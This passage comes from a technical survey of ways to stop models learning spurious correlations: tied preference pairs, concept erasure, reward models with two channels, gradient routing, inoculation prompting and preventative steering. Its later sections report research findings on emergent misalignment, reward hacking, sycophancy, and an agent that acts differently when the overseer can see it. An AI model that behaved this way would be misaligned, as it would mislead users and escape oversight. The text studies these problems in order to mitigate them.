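| 30% ties, with the usual difference in tone | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| 30% ties, with twice the usual difference in tone | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| Limit of very many ties | 0.80 | 0 |

The correctness weight rises because the model no longer relies partly on tone to predict which response wins. In the earlier case where winners have no lead in tone, the correctness weight falls from 1.25 towards 0.80, while the tone weight rises from −0.75 towards 0.

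Ties also resolve perfect confounding in this model. At $r = 1$, the ordinary pairs determine only the sum of the two weights, but the loss on the ties is lowest when the tone weight is zero. Any number of ties is therefore enough to determine both weights, although training may be slow if there are few. The developer does not need to find a case where the better answer sounds less confident.

### The stability assumption

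The formula shows that the spurious weight always shrinks when there is a single spurious feature and the ties are exact. With several spurious features, the theorem needs an extra condition, so Moya and colleagues assume that adding ties does not increase the combined pull towards those features, after allowing for how the causal weights readjust.

This can fail when two spurious features offset each other. Suppose length and formatting each have a correlation of 0.8 with correctness and are otherwise unrelated. The model gives length a positive weight and heavy formatting an equal negative weight, so their effects partly cancel on ordinary pairs. Ties that differ only in formatting remove the formatting weight, which then no longer offsets the length weight. With very many such ties, the average squared effect of the two features on the margin rises by about 39%, even though neither weight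 has grown. Ties that differ in length as well would avoid this.

Small, random differences in quality between tied responses matter less, because they penalize the causal weights only slightly. In one linear simulation, the average squared difference within a tie was 0.1 for each causal feature and 5 for each spurious one, and the ties still sharply reduced the spurious weights.

### The hotel experiment

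Moya and colleagues tested tie training with a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on the earlier hotel comparisons, in which irrelevant details were closely correlated with a hotel's true value. They added about 2,100 ties between hotels of nearly equal value to the 5,000 ordinary pairs, so ties made up 30% of the enlarged set.

In the informative ties, one randomly chosen hotel got the most attractive irrelevant details and the other got the least attractive. In the uninformative ties, the irrelevant details followed the hotels' true value, as in the ordinary data.

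| Test pairs | Ordinary DPO | Uninformative ties | Informative ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same correlation as in training | 92% | 91% | 92% |
| Correlation removed | 74% | 82% | 83% |
| Correlation reversed | 64% | 77% | 87% |

Extra data cannot explain the whole gain, because both kinds of tie added the same number of examples, yet the model trained on informative ties scored 10 points higher when the correlation was reversed. Oddly, that model also scored higher with the correlation reversed than with it removed, although any remaining reliance on the irrelevant details should hurt most under reversal. The extreme contrasts in the informative ties may have prepared the model unusually well for the reversed test.

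In a separate comparison over five training runs, a training set with 10% ties raised accuracy under reversal by 11.4 points, about half the gain from one with 50% ties. In the neural network experiment where accuracy had stayed near 25% regardless of the amount of data, accuracy rose to about 70% when ties made up a quarter of the training set.

### Choosing which ties to use

Some ties correct a model far more than others. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues calculate how much each one would help. They measure spurious reliance by $E$, the average squared contribution of the spurious features to the margin. If tie $j$ joins the training data with a small weight, $E$ falls in proportion to the tie's influence:

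$$A_j = \frac{\beta}{2N}\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{m_j}{2}\right)\,\nabla_s E\cdot K_s^{-1}d_j.$$

Here $N$ is the number of ordinary pairs, $m_j$ is the current model's margin on the tie, and $d_j$ is the difference between the two responses in their spurious features. The gradient $\nabla_s E$ gives the direction in which reliance grows fastest. The matrix $K_s$ describes how strongly the ordinary pairs constrain changes in the spurious weights once the causal weights have readjusted.

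The $\tanh$ factor measures how strongly the tie pushes the model, and the last factor measures whether that push is in a useful direction. A tie that the model already scores equally has $m_j = 0$ and no influence. A negative $A_j$ means the tie would make the reliance worse. For small weights the influences add up, so the best set of a given size is the ties with the highest $A_j$.

Computing the influence requires gradients and an estimate of $K_s$, which take a lot of compute for a language model. Computing the margin takes much less, because it only requires running the model on each response. If the differences $d_j$ follow a normal distribution with the same shape as in ordinary pairs, the expected influence is proportional to $m_j\tanh(m_j/2)$. A tie with a margin of 2 then has about 76 times the expected influence of one with a margin of 0.2, so the developer can choose the ties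 with the largest margins in either direction.

Moya and colleagues tested this on a new version of the hotel task and on a task with emojis. In the emoji task, the safe response always wins and usually contains more blue diamonds. Each task had 5,000 ordinary pairs and a pool of 2,000 ties. The table gives accuracy when the correlation is reversed. The Qwen3-4B results come from a single run.

| | 500 random ties | 500 ties with the largest margins | All 2,000 ties |
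|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, Llama-3.2-1B | 74.6% | 92.1% | 95.3% |
| Emojis, Llama-3.2-1B | 59.3% | 68.4% | 75.5% |
| Hotels, Qwen3-4B | 27.2% | 62.6% | about 82% |
| Emojis, Qwen3-4B | 63.4% | 71.1% | about 80% |

With Llama, training on 300 selected ties worked better than training on 750 random ones for hotels, and 500 selected ties worked better than 750 random ones for emojis. Accuracy under reversal could also rise because a model has learned to penalize the irrelevant details, so the researchers also tested with the correlation removed. Selection helped there too, with 92.9% accuracy on hotels compared with 85.7% for random ties. Selecting ties with the full influence calculation worked about as well as using the margin for Llama on hotels and worse on emojis, so the margin, which takes less compute, seems good enough.

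In practice, selecting ties saves less work than one might expect from these numbers. Someone still has to build all 2,000 ties, and training with 500 instead of all of them shortens the final run by only about a fifth. Selection also requires a model already trained on the ordinary pairs. A developer correcting a finished model will have one, but otherwise the extra run uses more compute than selection saves.

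Adding ties after the model had finished training worked much less well than retraining it with them. With all 2,000 hotel ties, the retrained Llama model reached 95.3% accuracy under reversal, while the model that continued from its earlier training reached 80.2%. The continued model's accuracy had improved, but its average squared margin on held-out ties rose from 27.4 before it trained on any ties to 32.8, so by this measure its reliance on the irrelevant details had not fallen.

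Ties can also reduce accuracy while the correlation still holds. On the emoji task, Llama's accuracy on pairs like those in training fell from 96.1% to 92.6% with the full pool. The hotel task showed no such loss.

Selecting by margin could backfire with a less carefully built pool. The tied responses in these experiments had the same relevant content by construction. If a pool contains false ties, where one response is truly better, a good model will give many of them large margins. Selecting by margin would then favour these false ties and train the model to ignore real differences in quality.

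### Slight preferences and aimed preferences

A developer who has two nearly equal responses could compare them more closely, decide which is slightly better and train on that preference. If such judgments are accurate, the more confident response wins about half the time across many pairs, and the model also learns a little about quality. The smaller the difference in quality, the less the model learns about it, and when there is no difference the pair is an ordinary tie.

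The drawback is that a judge is most likely to be swayed by tone when the call is close. Suppose the judge picks the confident response in 60% of pairs that differ only in tone. The loss on those pairs is lowest at a margin of $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$, rather than the zero that coin-flip labels would give, so training on them teaches a lasting preference for confidence.

Another option is to use aimed preferences, which are preference pairs from the conflict cells, where the better response scores lower on the spurious feature. They correct a model faster than ties do. If tone adds 0.2 to the margin of the confident response and the difference in quality is small, an aimed pair pushes against tone about 11 times as hard as a tie does on average. If tone adds 4, it pushes only about twice as hard.

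However, aimed pairs keep training the model against the spurious feature even after it has stopped relying on that feature, so too many of them can make a model averse to confident answers. Ties stop having an effect once the feature's weight reaches zero. Aimed pairs also require the developer to know the spurious feature, whereas ties reduce the weight on any spurious feature that differs between the two responses. If a developer can name the feature and find enough examples, combining a moderate number of aimed pairs with ties seems better than using either alone, since the ties would limit any overshoot.

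### Judging that two responses are equally good

The most serious objection to tied pairs is that labeling them requires the judgment the developer lacks. Someone who could reliably tell when a confident and a hesitant answer are equally good could also label ordinary pairs correctly.

The objection is right about ties that come from a biased judge. Suppose the judge scores each response by its correctness plus half its confidence. Two responses then seem equal when a lead of 1 in confidence makes up for a deficit of 0.5 in correctness. The margin on such a pair is zero only if

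$$\tilde\theta_s = \tfrac12\,\tilde\theta_c,$$

so training on these ties teaches the model the judge's own bias, and more of them only teach it more firmly. Random errors are much less harmful than errors that follow the correlated concept.

A developer can create some tied pairs without judging the quality of the responses, knowing only that the edit is harmless. For example, deleting the emojis from a response leaves its content unchanged. More extensive edits are less safe, and Srivastava and colleagues warn that even a paraphrase can change the content by accident.

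Sycophancy is even harder to address with tied pairs, because a reply that accepts a user's false claim is not as good as one that corrects it. The developer would have to use questions where agreeing and disagreeing are equally acceptable, such as matters of taste, and a model that learns to be indifferent to agreement on those questions might still favor it on questions of fact.

Ties can still help when careful judgment is available but takes too long to apply to every pair. Experts might spend an hour on each of a thousand ties, while ordinary annotators spend a minute on each of the other pairs. The ties would then reduce the model's reliance on features that mislead hurried annotators but not experts. If the hurried labels favour those features, the other pairs will still train the model to rely on them, and the ties will only partly offset this. The model could also still rely on features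 that mislead the experts.

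## Separating concepts in the model's representations

Counterfactual examples and ties change what a model trains on, while other methods change its activations. Some of these methods remove the correlated concept, and others store the two concepts in different places, so that a classifier or a later layer can use one without the other.

### Linear concept erasure

*Concept erasure* changes a model's activations so that a given concept can no longer be predicted from them. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), an early linear method from 2020, trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, deletes the direction that the classifier uses, and trains a new classifier on what remains. It repeats this until no linear classifier can predict the concept. Each round also removes anything else stored in the deleted direction.

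Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, replaced this loop with a formula. They proved that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of the concept. This condition, *linear guardedness*, is equivalent to zero covariance between the activations and the concept. Many transformations achieve it, and LEACE is the one that changes the activations least on average:

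$$r(x) = x - W^{+}P\,W\,(x-\mathbb{E}[x]).$$

Here $W$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, $P$ picks out the directions that vary with the concept after rescaling, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. For a concept with two values, $P$ picks out a single direction.

LEACE's guarantee holds only for linear classifiers, and only on the data the developer used to fit the formula. Because language models are not linear, Belrose and colleagues also apply LEACE at every layer in turn, so that later layers cannot rebuild the concept from traces a linear classifier could read.

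### What erasure does to a correlated concept

Let $A$ be $+1$ for code and $-1$ for prose, and let $B$ be $+1$ for Spanish and $-1$ for English. Each value occurs half of the time, and $A = B$ in 90% of passages, so their correlation is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$.

Suppose a model represents each passage by two numbers, $A$ and $B$. Erasing language with LEACE turns $(A, B)$ into $(A - 0.8B,\ 0)$. This sets the second number to zero, as the developer wanted, but it also changes the first. $A$ has a correlation of 0.8 with language, so a linear classifier could still predict language from $A$ if LEACE left it unchanged.

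| | Share of passages | Score for code before erasure | Score after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish code | 45% | 1 | 0.2 |
| English code | 5% | 1 | 1.8 |
| English prose | 45% | −1 | −0.2 |
| Spanish prose | 5% | −1 | −1.8 |

Erasure lowers the margin for the correct label from 1 to 0.2 in the agreeing cells and raises it to 1.8 in the conflict cells, which is the reverse of what a shortcut does. If the score also contains random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the classifier's overall accuracy falls from about 98% to 69%, with 66% in the agreeing cells and nearly 100% in the conflict cells.

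For a general correlation $r$, the margins are $1-r$ and $1+r$. Under perfect confounding, $r = 1$ and the margin is zero on every training passage, so the passages provide no training signal.

Language can also still be recovered from the score among code passages, where 0.2 means Spanish and 1.8 means English. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, call this conditional leakage. They prove that if two binary concepts $A$ and $B$ are correlated, no representation can hide $B$ from linear classifiers both overall and within each value of $A$ while keeping any linear signal for $A$.

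In the example, suppose that language doesn't affect the average representation within code or within prose, and call these two averages $m_+$ and $m_-$. The average is then $0.9m_+ + 0.1m_-$ for Spanish passages and $0.1m_+ + 0.9m_-$ for English passages, a difference of $0.8(m_+ - m_-)$. Hiding language overall requires this difference to be zero, so the averages for code and prose must be equal.

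A developer who wants a classifier to rely on code only needs to hide language within each label, not overall, because code itself predicts language in this data. A variant of LEACE by He et al. removes the average difference between the values of $B$ separately for each value of $A$. In the example, it deletes the second number and leaves $A$ unchanged.

The variant was tested on image models, with chest X-rays as the practical case. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to erase was a chest tube, which doctors often insert to treat one. The variant recovered most of the accuracy that a linear classifier had lost under LEACE, while leakage of information about the tube within each diagnosis stayed close to LEACE's level. The method needs labels for both concepts and examples of all four combinations of collapsed lung and chest tube, present or absent, so it also fails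 when the two concepts are perfectly confounded.

### Erasing one concept while preserving another

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLICE, which removes all covariance with the unwanted concept, as LEACE does, but also leaves the covariance with the wanted concept unchanged.

In the example, SPLICE takes the score left after LEACE and divides it by 0.36. The margins become 0.56 in the agreeing cells and 5 in the conflict cells, so the average over all passages returns to 1, its value before erasure. The margin in the conflict cells is still nine times the margin in the agreeing cells. Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that a linear classifier retrained after erasure, without a penalty on large weights, makes the same predictions after SPLICE as after LEACE. SPLICE can help only if the developer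 uses such a penalty or leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

Language models are usually in the second situation. Holstege and colleagues gave Llama models unfinished sentences about people in different professions and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. Some professions are male by stereotype, such as plumber, and others by definition, such as waiter as opposed to waitress. The table shows how much a one-unit rise in a profession's stereotype or factual score multiplies the odds of "he", so a value of 1 means no effect.

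| | Stereotype, Llama 2 7B | Fact, Llama 2 7B | Stereotype, Llama 3 8B | Fact, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.59 | 15.71 | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 | 0.82 | 13.43 |

Both methods nearly remove the effect of stereotypes, and slightly reverse it. SPLICE keeps more of the factual effect than LEACE does, but preserving a covariance evidently does not guarantee preserving behaviour, because the factual effect rose by half in one model and fell by almost a third in the other. These results come from the last layer. Holstege and colleagues report that the method sometimes fails in middle layers.

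### Nonlinear erasure

In the worked example, the scores after LEACE run from −1.8 (Spanish) through −0.2 (English) and 0.2 (Spanish) to 1.8 (English). No single cut-off separates the languages, but a small neural network could easily learn the pattern.

*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) measured how much of an erased concept nonlinear probes can recover. It erased sycophancy, gender or safety from the representations of 13 language models while limiting how much this damaged one related concept, such as profession when erasing gender. When that damage was at most one percentage point, a newly trained nonlinear probe was still more accurate than guessing the majority class, on average by about 19 percentage points after LEACE and 15 after INLP.

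Their own method trains a nonlinear probe and repeatedly moves each activation in the direction that most reduces the probe's ability to detect the concept. It moves activations only along directions in which similar, unedited activations vary, on the theory that other movements destroy unrelated information. The strongest version starts with LEACE and another linear step. With up to three points of damage allowed, this version reduced the probe's accuracy to chance in 32 of the 39 combinations of model and concept.

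Gender was the hardest concept to erase, presumably because it correlates with profession. The strongest version erased gender in only 3 of the 13 models when damage to profession was limited to one point, but in 12 when the limit was five. Linear methods had already been enough to erase sycophancy. Avitan and colleagues checked for damage only to the related concept, so they would have missed damage to anything else. A different probe might also recover more of the erased concept.

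Some of the damage comes from the data, so no algorithm can avoid it. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) describes the aim as removing all information about one concept while keeping as much as possible of the rest. In the code example, suppose a representation carries no information about language. Any guess based on it will match $B$ half the time. Since $A$ differs from $B$ in only 10% of passages, the guess can match $A$ at most 60% of the time. LEACE avoids this limit only because nonlinear classifiers can still detect the language after LEACE is applied.

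The rest of the damage depends on the model. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) found that erasure did less harm in Llama and DeepSeek models than in BERT, and attributes this to their representations already separating the two concepts better. Erasure therefore does the least damage in models that probably need it least. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) also reports that strong erasure often deletes a large part of the representation.

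### Reward models with two channels

Erasure needs labels for the concept it removes. Several methods for reward models try to do without them by splitting the representation during training. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, call theirs CausalRM. A language model turns a prompt and response into an activation vector $h$, and an encoder splits $h$ into two parts. The "causal" part $z^c$ is supposed to hold what makes a response good, and the "non-causal" part $z^{nc}$ is supposed to hold features such as length. The reward depends only on $z^c$. The training objective is

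$$\min_{\text{model}}\ \max_{\text{adversary}}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1\mathcal{L}^{c}_{\text{KL}} + \lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \lambda_3\mathcal{L}^{nc}_{\text{KL}} - \lambda_4\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}.$$

The first term is the usual loss on preference pairs. The two KL terms penalize the information in each part, which discourages the encoder from keeping more than it needs. The reconstruction term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ requires the two parts together to reproduce $h$. The last term involves an adversary, a second predictor that infers the preferred response from $z^{nc}$ alone. The adversary is trained to minimize its own loss, while the encoder is trained to maximize that loss and so removes from $z^{nc}$ anything that predicts preferences.

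On mathematics problems, CausalRM's scores hardly depended on a solution's length. When Yang and colleagues grouped the preferred solutions by length, the groups' average scores had a standard deviation of only 0.03, while the other reward models gave longer solutions clearly lower scores. A language model trained against CausalRM correctly answered 74.0% of test problems like those in training, compared with 67.8% for one trained against an ordinary reward model.

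The sycophancy experiment added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. In the test pairs, the phrase appeared equally often in both. Training on the altered data instead of the original lowered an ordinary reward model's accuracy by 11.4 points and CausalRM's by 1.7 points. The experiment measures how well a reward model resists a stock phrase, which has little to do with whether it favours responses that endorse a user's false belief.

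It is unclear why CausalRM ignored the phrase, because nothing in the objective marks the phrase as irrelevant. When only one response in a training pair has the phrase, that response is preferred 94% of the time. Encoding the phrase in $z^c$ therefore lowers the preference loss, while the adversary penalizes the encoder for putting it in $z^{nc}$. Both terms push any feature that predicts preferences into the "causal" part, whether or not it makes a response better.

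The penalty on information may account for much of the benefit. InfoRM, an earlier method with such a penalty but no second channel, lost only 4.0 points in the same test. Such a penalty favours whatever predicts preferences most compactly, which could as easily be a confident tone as a correct argument.

### Why unlabelled data cannot identify the concepts

A more ambitious goal, called unsupervised disentanglement, is for a model to discover the separate concepts behind its data without labels. Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that this is impossible without further assumptions about the data or the model.

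Suppose two independent quantities $z_1$ and $z_2$, each with a standard normal distribution, generate the data. Now define

$$u = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad v = \frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

Suppose two independent standard normal quantities, $z_1$ and $z_2$, determine the data. Rotating them gives two mixtures that are also independent and standard normal, and that determine the data just as completely. A description based on the mixtures gives every possible observation the same probability as one based on $z_1$ and $z_2$, so no amount of data can distinguish the two descriptions. The same argument applies to other continuous distributions, because one can convert the quantities to normal ones, rotate them and convert them back.

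Correlated concepts are even harder to separate, because many disentanglement methods look for statistically independent factors. Code and Spanish are correlated, but their sum $A+B$ and difference $A-B$ are not, so a method that looks for uncorrelated factors might find these instead of the two concepts the developer had in mind. The sum distinguishes Spanish code from English prose, and the difference is nonzero only in the conflict cells.

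The theorem allows for methods that add information, and even a few labels or pairs that differ in one known respect can be enough to rule out the mixtures. Some methods that look unsupervised do add such information. *CURE* (Kocak, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes its method as unsupervised, but the method begins by having GPT-4o label the subject of each review, such as food or music. Nobody has to label anything by hand, but the method relies on these labels to identify which concept to remove.

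CURE trains a small network on top of a frozen language model to strip the subject from each representation, until a subject classifier gives nearly equal probability to every subject. A second network is trained to rebuild the original representation from the stripped one, which penalizes the first network for discarding too much information. A final module moves each representation towards its stripped version by an amount the developer chooses. The module can also move representations the other way, to strengthen the correlation for a setting where it will hold.

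Kocak and colleagues trained sentiment classifiers on reviews in which subject and sentiment were correlated, then tested them on reviews with balanced subjects. With the language model RoBERTa, CURE raised accuracy over ordinary training from 78.8% to 83.5% on film reviews and from 89.3% to 91.5% on Yelp reviews. Without the rebuilding step, accuracy on Yelp was only 79.8%, well below that of ordinary training. The stripping step only has to confuse one particular classifier, so a new classifier might still detect the subject in the stripped representation.

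### Readable concepts and used concepts

All these methods assume that a correlated concept does harm when it is present in the activations. A model cannot be using a concept that no classifier of any kind could read from its activations. But a classifier may be able to read a concept that the model does not use, because activations contain much information that never affects the output.

Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, proposes a way to tell harmful cases from harmless ones. It fits one linear probe for the task label and another for the shortcut, and takes the size of the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors:

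$$\text{entanglement} = |\cos(w_{\text{label}}, w_{\text{shortcut}})|.$$

A score of 0 means the two probes use perpendicular directions, and a score of 1 means they use the same direction. Singh fine-tuned two models with about 1 billion parameters to classify the sentiment of film reviews. In one version of the data, 99% of the negative reviews were in capitals and 99% of the positive ones were in lower case. In another, the reviews began with "Speaker 1:" or "Speaker 2:" depending on their sentiment.

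Probes could read the speaker label almost perfectly, yet Gemma 3 1B classified 84% of ordinary reviews correctly after training with it, compared with 60% after training with capitals. Entanglement was also lower for the speaker label than for capitals. So a model does not necessarily rely mainly on a shortcut just because probes can read it easily.

The entanglement measure itself has less support. Llama 3.2 1B lost about 30 points when the speaker label was missing, although its entanglement was low. Its plotted entanglement for the speaker label was also in roughly the same range as for a third shortcut, word overlap between two sentences, which the paper treats as really entangled. The probes for the sentiment task had only 100 examples, far fewer than the activations have dimensions, so their directions must be noisy. For probes on averaged activations, the angle between two concepts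 does not affect which one the probe relies on, though this may not hold for fine-tuning.

Singh also added a penalty on entanglement to the training loss. The penalty raised accuracy in four combinations of model and shortcut, by exactly 10.0 points each time, which is oddly regular. The plots that should show variation between training runs are labeled "illustrative". The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on the penalty.

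Erasing a concept and watching how the model's behaviour changes is a more direct test of whether the model uses it. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE this way to study how much language models depend on parts of speech. The result is hard to interpret when concepts are correlated. In the worked example, erasing language cuts the margin for code to 0.2 in most passages, so even a classifier that never used language would make many more mistakes.

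### Gradient routing

Erasure tries to separate concepts that a model has already mixed. Gradient routing tries to stop the mixing by deciding in advance which part of a network learns from which data. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, attach a mask $m$ to each training example. If $a$ is the output of some part of the network, the next part receives

$$m\,a + (1-m)\,\text{stop}(a),$$

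where $\text{stop}(a)$ has the same value as $a$ but passes no gradient back. The sum equals $a$ whatever the mask is, so the whole network still takes part in every prediction. Where $m = 0$, however, the example changes nothing in the weights that produced $a$.

In the simplest experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. They sent the gradients for digits 0–4 to the first half of these numbers and those for digits 5–9 to the second half. A decoder that saw only the second half could redraw digits 5–9 but produced nearly the same blur for digits 0–4.

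Routing a few examples also brought related material into the same region. In a language model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one dimension of the activations. The words most closely tied to that dimension later included "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Sacramento". They call this absorption. Once a region has learned something useful from the routed data, it also helps to predict similar data, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from. Gradient starvation, which usually lets a shortcut prevent the model from learning the intended concept, would here help the developer.

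Absorption matters most when labels are incomplete. The researchers tried to remove the ability to write about forests from a small model trained on children's stories. When they had labelled only some of the forest stories, routing those and then deleting the region removed more of the ability than leaving them out of training, but it also harmed the model's performance on other stories more. In a model with 700 million parameters, they routed 20 words related to virology, deleted the region and retrained the model briefly. Its loss rose by 0.18 on biology texts and by 0.03 on general web text. The rise on biology texts was almost as large when they left the 20 words out of the calculation.

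The experiment closest to the problem of correlated concepts used an agent in a small grid with a diamond and a ghost. The agent was supposed to reach the diamond, but only in some episodes the developer could see which of the two it had reached. Ordinary training gave a reward of 1 for reaching either one, unless the developer could see that it was the ghost. Agents learned to avoid ghosts when the developer could see them and to go to nearby ghosts otherwise.

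With gradient routing, the agent had a separate module for each square, and episodes with a visible outcome updated only the matching module. After training, the researchers kept the diamond module and switched off the other. With 5% of outcomes visible, this agent did about as well as the alternatives did with 30%.

The original 2024 method is sensitive to the choice of masks and slow to train. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) trained models on Wikipedia and tried to remove their knowledge of biology. A model trained with the original method finished with roughly the losses that an ordinary model trained on loosely filtered data had reached a fifth of the way through training. The paper's variant gave a better trade-off between forgetting biology and keeping other knowledge. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) adds small modules to each layer, one for each category of data.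 Developers can remove a category's modules after training to switch off the matching ability.

These later studies separate kinds of documents, which is easier than separating two properties of the same document. A developer has no clear way to decide where to route a Spanish program, because the same tokens carry both concepts. Absorption suggests a way around this. The developer could route Spanish essays to a removable module, let that module contribute to predictions on Spanish programs, and delete it after training. If the module had absorbed the language cue, the rest of the network would have had to learn to recognize code. None of these experiments tried this, and the module might also absorb part of the code concept.

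## Supplying the unwanted trait during training

Gradient routing collects unwanted learning in a part of the network that the developer later deletes. Another group of methods supplies the unwanted trait from outside during training and removes it afterwards. If the model already behaves like the training examples, training does little to build the trait into the weights.

These methods suit data in which every example shows two traits and the developer wants only one. Suppose every example answer is in Spanish and all capitals, and the developer wants only the capitals. The conflict cells are empty, since the data contain no English in all capitals and no Spanish with normal capitalization. A classifier trained on such data usually follows one feature, but a model that writes text can show both traits at once, and ordinary fine-tuning teaches it both. The goal is *selective generalization*,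 in which the model shows the wanted trait on new prompts without the unwanted one.

### Emergent misalignment

Many of the experiments concern *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The trained model also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes one interpretation, that the training changes the model's whole character as an assistant. The model would then write insecure code because its character had become malicious, and it would behave maliciously in other situations for the same reason.

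The effect is less common than the first results suggested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. It also appeared late in training. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. Early stopping works only if the model learns the wanted trait first, so it would probably not separate capitals from Spanish, because a model may well learn both at the same time.

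### Inoculation prompting

Two papers introduced *inoculation prompting* in October 2025. The developer writes a short instruction that requests the unwanted trait, such as "You always speak in Spanish", and adds it to every training prompt without changing the example answers. After ordinary fine-tuning on this data, the developer uses the model without the instruction.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) tried this on school mathematics problems with answers in capitalized Spanish. The table shows how often the small model Qwen2.5-7B produced each trait without the other after this training. The tests used a neutral instruction, either alone or with "Be concise" added.

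| Training | Capitalized English, neutral | Capitalized English, concise | Uncapitalized Spanish, neutral | Uncapitalized Spanish, concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | 1% | 2% | 3% | 0% |
| Inoculated against Spanish | 35% | 75% | 4% | 0% |
| Inoculated against capitals | 0% | 0% | 100% | 96% |

Neither inoculated model was trained on the combination it learned to produce. Inoculation worked almost perfectly against capitals but less well against Spanish, where adding two words to the test instruction more than doubled the share of capitalized English. The larger model GPT-4.1 almost never answered in Spanish after inoculation against it, but it also used capitals less reliably.

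Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on four tasks, including one with a correlation like those in earlier sections. They selected restaurant reviews so that those mentioning ambiance always had a sentiment score of 3 or 4 and the rest had 0, 1 or 2. During training, they told the model that reviews in the ambiance category have higher sentiment. On test reviews with the opposite pattern, the best wording of this instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the correlation. Instructions that named a different concept, such as food, did much worse.

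The most useful instructions already made the untrained model rely on ambiance. Across all the instructions in this experiment, the correlation between this effect and the later protection was 0.90. On the other three tasks, it was between 0.57 and 0.69. Developers can therefore use this effect as a rough guide when comparing candidate instructions before training.

The instruction also has to name the right trait. In another experiment, the training examples showed a user proposing a correct solution to a mathematics problem, and the model praising the user and confirming the answer. Instructions to praise the user during training reduced later praise, but the model still agreed with wrong solutions. Telling the model during training that the user was correct reduced false agreement in most cases. Small changes in wording mattered, and "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked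 far better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

The largest reported application is in reinforcement learning, where models sometimes learn *reward hacking*, or earning reward by exploiting flaws in the grading. For example, a model might write code that passes only the visible tests. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 result by MacDiarmid and colleagues that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90% in production training. Reinforcement learning adds a risk. Because the model generates its own training answers, an instruction that permits cheating can lead it to try cheating more often.

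### Why the instruction reduces learning

The likely reason resembles gradient starvation. If the instruction already makes Spanish likely, training on the Spanish words in an example changes the model little. The capitals are still unlikely, so the model has to learn them.

Wichers and colleagues turn this into a simple formula. Let $T_0$ be how strongly the model shows a trait before training under normal prompts, and $T_s$ how strongly it shows the trait with the inoculation instruction. Let $T^*$ be the level in the training examples. If training brings the model to that level with the instruction present, and a share $k$ of the change carries over to normal prompts, the final level under normal prompts is

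$$T_{\text{after}} = T_0 + k\,(T^* - T_s).$$

Suppose the examples score 80 out of 100 for playfulness, the model normally scores 20, and $k = 1$. Ordinary training raises the model's score to 80. If the instruction already raises it to 70, training adds only 10 points, and the model scores 30 once the instruction is removed. If the instruction raised it to 90, the model would end at 10, less playful than before training.

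The formula also applies to the wanted trait, so the instruction should not affect that trait. Wichers and colleagues first trained a model on playful, brief answers and inoculated against brevity. The model learned almost as much playfulness as without inoculation, and almost none of the brevity. They then used empathetic, playful answers and inoculated against playfulness. The model also failed to learn empathy, probably because asking for playful answers makes them more empathetic too. Inoculation is therefore likely to work poorly on traits that naturally occur together, which may include warmth and agreement with the user.

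Tan and colleagues found further evidence that an instruction protects a model only if it evokes the trait. They first taught a model that it speaks German when told "You are Alice" and Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then fine-tuned it on German answers under the Alice instruction, and it still spoke Spanish as Bob. When they skipped the first stage, so that the model had not learned to associate Alice with German, the same fine-tuning made it speak German as Bob too. A version with capitals in place of German gave weaker results.

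### Preventative steering

A developer can also supply the trait by changing the model's activations directly. *Preventative steering*, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025, adds a fixed vector to the activations at one layer throughout training:

$$\tilde h = h + \epsilon v.$$

The vector $v$ is the average activation on answers that show the trait minus the average on answers that show its opposite. The number $\epsilon$ sets the vector's strength. After training, the developer removes the vector.

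In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) compared steering with inoculation prompting. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on malicious answers written entirely in capitals. The capitals were a harmless trait that the model should still learn. They set the strength of each method so that roughly half of the capitalization remained, then rated the model's maliciousness from 0 to 100.

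| | Malice score | Capitalization |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.9 | 99.4% |
| Preventative steering | 37.5 | 50.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 31.5 | 54.8% |

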